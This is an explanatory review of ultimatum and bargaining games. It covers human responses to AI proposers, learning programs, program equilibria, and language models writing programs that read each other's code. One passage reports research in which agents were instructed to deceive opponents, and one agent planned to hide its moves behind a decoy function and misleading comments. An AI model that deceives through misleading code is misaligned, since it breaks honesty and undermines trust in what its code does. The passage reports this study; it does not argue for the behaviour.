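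We can learn little about very low offers from the Osaka result, because GPT-5.4 opened with 40 points in 253 of 260 games. An offer of 40 isn't especially insulting, and a responder who refused it could earn at most 40, even by keeping all 100 points at the second stage. Still, when nobody would receive the AI's points, responders refused 18 of its 130 opening offers, and their counteroffers show that each time they expected to earn less than they would have by accepting.

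A few experiments point the other way. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans. The results may differ partly because of the size of the offers and partly because of what participants believed about the machine. People may well treat a language model that seems to bargain more like a person than they would a computer that picks at random.

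### Who gets the computer's money

Refusing a person's offer takes money from that person, but refusing a computer's offer may hurt nobody. Ozkes and colleagues therefore had some algorithms earn money for a human. Participants were more willing to give up higher payoffs when they played against these algorithms.

Fu and colleagues tried something similar with a third group of 26 participants, whose payment depended half the time on what an AI agent had earned against somebody else. Responders accepted 97.6% of the AI's offers below 50, compared with 86.0% when nobody received its points. Fu and colleagues interpret this as concern for the person who would lose money. If so, responders were more lenient towards an unequal offer when a human benefited from it. They would have been less lenient if they simply disliked earning less than other people.

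Participants may have accepted out of self-interest rather than kindness, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. To avoid hinting at the behaviour they expected, the researchers told participants only that their own payment might depend on the AI agent's earnings, not that the AI's points could go to someone else. A participant who thought she might be paid what her opponent earned had a selfish reason to accept, since a refusal could cost them both.

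### Playing through a program

The same question arises when people let a program act for them. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment in which ChatGPT made decisions for some players' partners. The remaining human players became less fair, less trusting and less cooperative. Fu and colleagues report that proposers in the ultimatum game offered less when a language model decided for the responder.

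Proposers in Osaka also offered less to the AI, 38.2 points on average compared with 41.7 for a human. When the AI had a human beneficiary, the average offer was almost the same, at 38.3 points. The AI refused about 17% of offers below 50, slightly more than people did, so any proposers who expected it to be more forgiving were mistaken. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), people faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI. In their first proposals, they offered an average of 3.33 points to the one labelled human and 2.39 to the one labelled AI. The gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds.

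Responders may avoid bargaining with machines when they have a choice. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let responders choose between a human, a human with an AI adviser, and an autonomous AI. Many preferred a human even when this cost them money. People seem happier to use a program than to bargain with one. In *Impact of Algorithmic Decision Making on Human Behavior*, a series of ultimatum experiments with 1,178 participants, users were willing to consult a decision-support system whose workings they could not see. They made better decisions with it, and players reached agreement more often.

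A person who delegates must also decide whether the program should refuse any offers. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) starts from the idea that people see enforcing fairness as a job for moral agents. It therefore hypothesises that people find it less appropriate for a language model to refuse a human's offer on someone's behalf than for that person to refuse it. It also hypothesises that they find it more appropriate for a human to refuse an offer from a model. If proposers share these attitudes and expect the model to accept, a responder who delegates would benefit from showing them the model's rule for refusing.

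### Programs that learn what an opponent accepts

Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, simulated the game with programs that have no sense of fairness and learn only from their earnings. Each program records the average payoff from each action and usually chooses the action with the highest average so far, but occasionally tries another at random.

In the first simulation, both players learned, neither remembered the previous round, and they had 63 units to divide. The proposer always ended up offering fewer than 10. The responder learned to accept anything, because refusing always left it with nothing and it had no way to learn that a refusal might improve the next offer.

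The researchers then put a learning proposer against a responder with a fixed minimum. When the minimum was 40 out of 100, the proposer learned to offer 40. When the minimum moved between 35 and 60 over thousands of rounds, the proposer's offers followed it. It would presumably have learned to offer 90 to a responder that refused anything less, since that still leaves it 10. Anyone who can send a fixed program could therefore exploit a proposer that learns this way by setting a high minimum.

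A minimum that rotated through 40, 50 and 60 was harder for the learner, which settled on offering 60 every time. This is the best constant offer because it keeps 40 in every round. Offering 50 succeeds in two rounds out of three and averages about 33, and offering 40 averages 20. A proposer that could follow the rotation would average 50, but this learner had no memory of previous moves.

When both players learned and remembered the last round, they settled on giving the responder 55 or 56 out of 100. Zhong and colleagues could not explain why the responder got more than half. It got much more than in the first simulation partly because they programmed it to raise its minimum to any offer it accepted, so it refused anything lower in the next round. The simulation shows that such refusals can earn the responder more in repeated play, but not that a learner would discover them by itself.

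Learners sometimes scored lower than fixed programs. In a population of fixed programs that demanded 30, 50 or 70, a learner averaged 40.1 points, while the programs that demanded 50 averaged 43.8. When learners could also meet each other, their average fell to 30.2, and the average for programs that demanded 50 fell to 35.1.

### Inequality, habit and small stakes

If people refuse low offers because of the proposer's choice rather than the amount, they should refuse a low offer from someone who could have offered more and accept the same amount from something that can't choose. The effect of the proposer's alternatives supports the first prediction. The second is only partly right, since people also refuse offers from computers and from proposers who had no alternative.

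A dislike of inequality could explain some of those remaining refusals. Refusing an 8:2 split leaves both players with nothing, and therefore equal, whether or not anybody chose the split. It could also explain why Sanfey's participants accepted more from a computer, because there was no other person for them to be poorer than. But it can't explain why the proposer's alternatives matter. In the working-paper version of their article, Falk and colleagues conclude that models need to include both a concern for how the money ends up and a response to what the other player intended.

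Neither motive explains refusals in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps her share even if the responder refuses his. Refusing in this game makes the division more unequal and doesn't punish her. In experiments by Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), about 40% of participants still refused unfair offers.

Habit might explain this. In everyday life, people often meet again or hear about each other, so someone who accepts a bad deal can expect more of them. A person used to this may refuse in a laboratory even when refusing can't bring a better offer. Sanfey and colleagues tried to rule out reputation by telling participants that their partners would not learn how they had answered the others. But the participants later played a prisoner's dilemma with each of the same partners. The researchers acknowledge that this could have made the first game seem less final, but they doubt that it did,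 because participants in another of their experiments, which had no second game, refused almost exactly as often.

A habit of refusing people's offers would also carry over to computers to some extent, especially computers that bargain as people do, so it is hard to distinguish from an LDT-like policy of refusing whenever refusals might influence proposers in general. But if a responder knows that nobody could have based the offer on a prediction of him, he might still refuse out of habit, whereas under the policy he would take the money. The refusals of offers with no alternative look more like habit, or a dislike of inequality, than like the policy.

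When the stakes are small, acting on any of these motives costs little. Someone who refused half of the $2 offers and 60% of the $1 offers in Sanfey's experiment would give up about $3.20 of the $34 that the ten people offered. In *Money talks*, participants refused 56% of unfair offers when the stakes were low and 38% when they were high. Stakes can't explain the differences between human and computer proposers in the same experiment, because both offered the same amounts.

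## Which programs language models write and which survive selection

The folk theorem allows so many program equilibria that it does little to narrow down which programs anyone would submit. To find out, some researchers ask language models to write programs and play those programs against each other. Others simulate a population with a fixed set of programs, in which the more successful ones spread. Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma, so only part of it applies to dividing $10.

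### Asking a language model for a program

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether language models can tell what a program will do from its code. The researchers took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the researchers removed comments and disguised the class names, and for 84% when they replaced almost every name with a random string. All the models were less accurate on programs that randomise.

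Pairs of agents, all running on the model Kimi-K2, then wrote programs for each other to read. A match had ten stages. In each stage, an agent read its opponent's previous program, described a strategy in words, and turned it into Python code. The new program also received the opponent's current code when it ran. The two programs then played ten rounds of a game, and the agents saw the scores before writing again.

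One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The second game was the Coin Game, in which two players, one red and one blue, move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players therefore cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

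Each agent had one of three instructions. Maximisers tried only to raise their own score. Cooperative agents also aimed for a high score but were told not to deceive or harm the opponent except in self-defence. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, including through the way they wrote their code.

All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. Maximisers and deceptive agents exploited cooperative agents to some extent, but deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Maximisers were strongest in the Coin Game, while results in the prisoner's dilemma varied by pairing.

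In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent's program followed a simple rule and ignored the agent's strategy. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and respond to it, hiding the prediction behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The program it wrote makes the prediction but has no decoy or misleading comments. A predictable program is at a disadvantage in this game because a rival can get to the coins first.

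### From reading code to tit for tat

The programs examined each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler, and the agents settled on variants of tit for tat, which responds to the opponent's moves and ignores its code. But the agents still read their opponents' code between stages and reacted to it. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

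Two programs that play plain tit for tat are not a program equilibrium in a ten-round match. They earn 30 points each, but a program that cooperates nine times and defects in the last round earns 32 against tit for tat. The agents knew the number of rounds, so they could have found this improvement. A program that read its opponent's code could also have spotted the planned defection and refused to cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say their agents reached approximate program equilibria.

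In a separate test, another model, DeepSeek-V3, was asked to write programs that decide whether to cooperate by comparing the opponent's code with their own. These are looser versions of the copy-checker, which requires identical code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The two agents wrote their programs independently, but their instructions suggested starting by cooperating and using a strategy such as tit for tat when in doubt. We can't tell from this test how often the model would choose such a program without being asked.

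### Selection among three instructions

To find out which agents would do well in the long run, the researchers used replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory. In this model, a type's share of the population grows if the type earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less. If type i has share xᵢ and earns fᵢ against randomly chosen opponents, and the population's average earnings are f, then the type's share changes at the rate xᵢ(fᵢ − f).

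In the Coin Game, maximisers took over whatever the starting mixture of the three types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents survived there because tit for tat is effective and easy to write. They acknowledge that the models may have picked up such strategies from their training data.

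The simulation selects among three instructions by the average score of the agents given each one. It does not test whether another program could beat the survivors, though the tit-for-tat example suggests that one might.

### Writing a best response

A language model can also read the opponent's code before the game starts. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give o4-mini the opponent's code and ask for a program that does well against it. The model interprets the code much as a human programmer would, without having to prove anything about it. The researchers run the new program against the opponent and return the scores and any error messages to the model, which revises the program. Then the other side responds to the revised program in the same way. After several rounds, the procedure keeps the pair of programs with the highest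 total payoff, and these finished programs don't read each other.

Lin and colleagues tested this on three games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one, both players get 11 if they both choose the first of three options, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The agents found the best outcome almost immediately in all three games. They did worse in a game where two players had to gather food together on a grid. Their scores varied widely and fell towards the end, so the procedure returned the programs from the sixteenth step.

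In the $10 game, this method would preserve whatever split it began with, because the two demands in an efficient split are best responses to each other. Keeping the pair with the highest total payoff doesn't help, because all nine of these splits have the same total.

### Language models and fixed demands

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) comes closer to the $10 game. It has language models play against deterministic programs, including one that makes a "Nash demand" in bargaining games. These programs behave the same way towards every model, which makes the models easier to compare. This setup can show whether a model finds the best response to a fixed demand, but not whether it would refuse one to get better offers.

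*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an ultimatum game over $100. As the responder, a model states the smallest whole number of dollars it would accept before seeing an offer. The prompt doesn't say whether the proposer will see this number, and a high minimum can earn the responder more money only if the proposer sees it. The answer may therefore depend on the model's assumptions about the proposer as well as its preferences about unequal splits.

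### Eight programs with proven outcomes

Programs written by language models are often too complicated for anyone to prove how they will behave. Duclaux and colleagues instead study a small set of simple programs for the prisoner's dilemma. They specify what counts as a proof and measure its length in symbols. They use Lean to prove how the programs play each other. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code, but Lean checks every step, so it would reject a proof that contained an error.

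If both players cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other player loses 1. The last column of the table shows each program's score against DupocBot, which is FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs.

| Program | Rule | Points against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 2 |
| DefectBot | Always defects | 0 |
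| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent does to CooperateBot | 2 |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does to DefectBot | −1 |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | −1 |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it | 2 |
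| CupodBot | Defects only if it can prove that the opponent defects against it | −1 |

How DupocBot and CupodBot play each other had been an open question. Duclaux and colleagues answer it by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The swap turns each program into the other, and any proof one could find into an equally long proof for the other. Their proof searches therefore either both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs choose opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

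The equivalents in the $10 game are the prover and the more trusting program that demands $5 unless it can prove that the other program demands more. If $5 and $10 were the only possible demands, then by the same argument the prover would demand $10 and the trusting program $5. Both would get nothing, so the prover would not gain from the other program's trust.

The results for DupocBot against DBot and EBot rest on an unproven assumption. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that it defects against DefectBot, DupocBot has to show that its own search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation will fail. Nobody knows whether a proof of that failure can fit within DupocBot's length limit. Duclaux and colleagues assume it can't, then repeat their calculations assuming it can.

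### Which of the eight survive

When the programs can read each other fully, there are three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, both players always cooperate and earn 2 points each, and in the second, both always defect and earn nothing. The third kind has only one equilibrium, in which each player chooses CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time. The players then both cooperate in 11 out of 18 games and average 1.5 points each.

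In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot at least one time in nine. If a player chose CooperateBot more than two thirds of the time, the other could earn more than 2 points by always defecting. OBot earns 2 points against CooperateBot and 3 against TitForTatBot, so if a player used CooperateBot two thirds of the time and TitForTatBot more than two ninths of the time, the other could earn more than 2 points by using OBot. That leaves at least one ninth of the time, which only DupocBot can safely fill.

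Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, but all 1,000 runs of replicator dynamics, each started from a random mixture of the eight programs, reached full cooperation. In 955 runs, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived together. These three cooperate with each other and earn the same, so selection no longer favours DupocBot once the exploitative programs have gone.

Under the opposite assumption about short proofs, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. Under the original assumption, 97.5% reached full cooperation when the researchers added two "troll" programs that each defect against only one particular program. The troll that targets DupocBot cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. This troll resembles a game that penalises players for implementing LDT, since it punishes DupocBot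 for its code rather than its behaviour.

### Programs with only a belief about their opponent

In the next set of experiments, each program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each of the eight programs. The program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and it cooperates if the total reaches a level called its caution. Suppose the belief assigns 0.5 to DupocBot, 0.3 to TitForTatBot and 0.2 to DefectBot, and the program would cooperate with the first two but not with DefectBot. The total is 0.8, so the program cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but defects if its caution is 0.9.

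A belief gives more weight to programs that resemble the real opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measure resemblance by how differently two programs behave towards the eight opponents or by how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's. They define transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a transparency of 0.48 means the signal provides 1.44 bits on average.

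The table shows the lowest transparency at which they found a fully cooperative equilibrium.

| Caution | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges in the middle column, where they cycled endlessly and both players cooperated in about a fifth of games. More transparency therefore made cooperation possible in equilibrium and also led selection to produce it. These sharp thresholds depend on the assumption about short proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but cautious programs also have cooperative equilibria at some low levels of transparency,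 with gaps in between.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if players can change what their programs do without the other side noticing, and neither player randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

### What carries over to dividing $10

Under the same theorem, the nine efficient splits in the $10 game survive, but the 36 wasteful pairs of demands that readable code made possible do not. Hiding code therefore removes only wasteful agreements from this game, whereas it removes cooperation from the prisoner's dilemma. However, both players demanding $10 remains an equilibrium in the $10 game.

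Selection among fixed demands can also settle on a poor result. Suppose eight players in nine demand $9 and the rest demand $1. Everyone averages $1, while a newcomer who demands $5 averages only 56 cents and dies out.

Programs that read each other can do better. The table gives the payoffs in dollars to the program on the left. A prudent prover demands $9 from programs that yield to a rock, and the payoffs are calculated assuming that the yielder accepts the remaining $1.

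| | Against always $9 | Against a yielder | Against a prudent prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Yielder | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Prudent prover | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Without the prudent prover, replicator dynamics leads to the same mixture as in the commitment race, where 80% of players always demand $9, the rest yield, and the average payoff is $1.80. The prover earns as much as the $9 program against both of these programs and $5 more against other provers, so it gradually replaces the $9 program. Once fewer than 80% of players always demand $9, the prover also earns more than the yielder. Eventually only provers remain, and they split the money evenly. The prover makes this even split stable by refusing to be exploited, as DupocBot does for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

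The split is even here because all the programs belong to one population and meet their own copies. A program that never demanded less than $7 would get nothing against itself. But if buyers only meet sellers, selection need not favour $5. Suppose every buyer's program demands $7 if it can prove that the seller's demands at most $3, every seller's program demands $3 if it can prove that the buyer's demands at most $7, and both demand $10 if they find no proof. A seller who switches to the same kind of program for an even split then gets nothing, so the unequal division survives.
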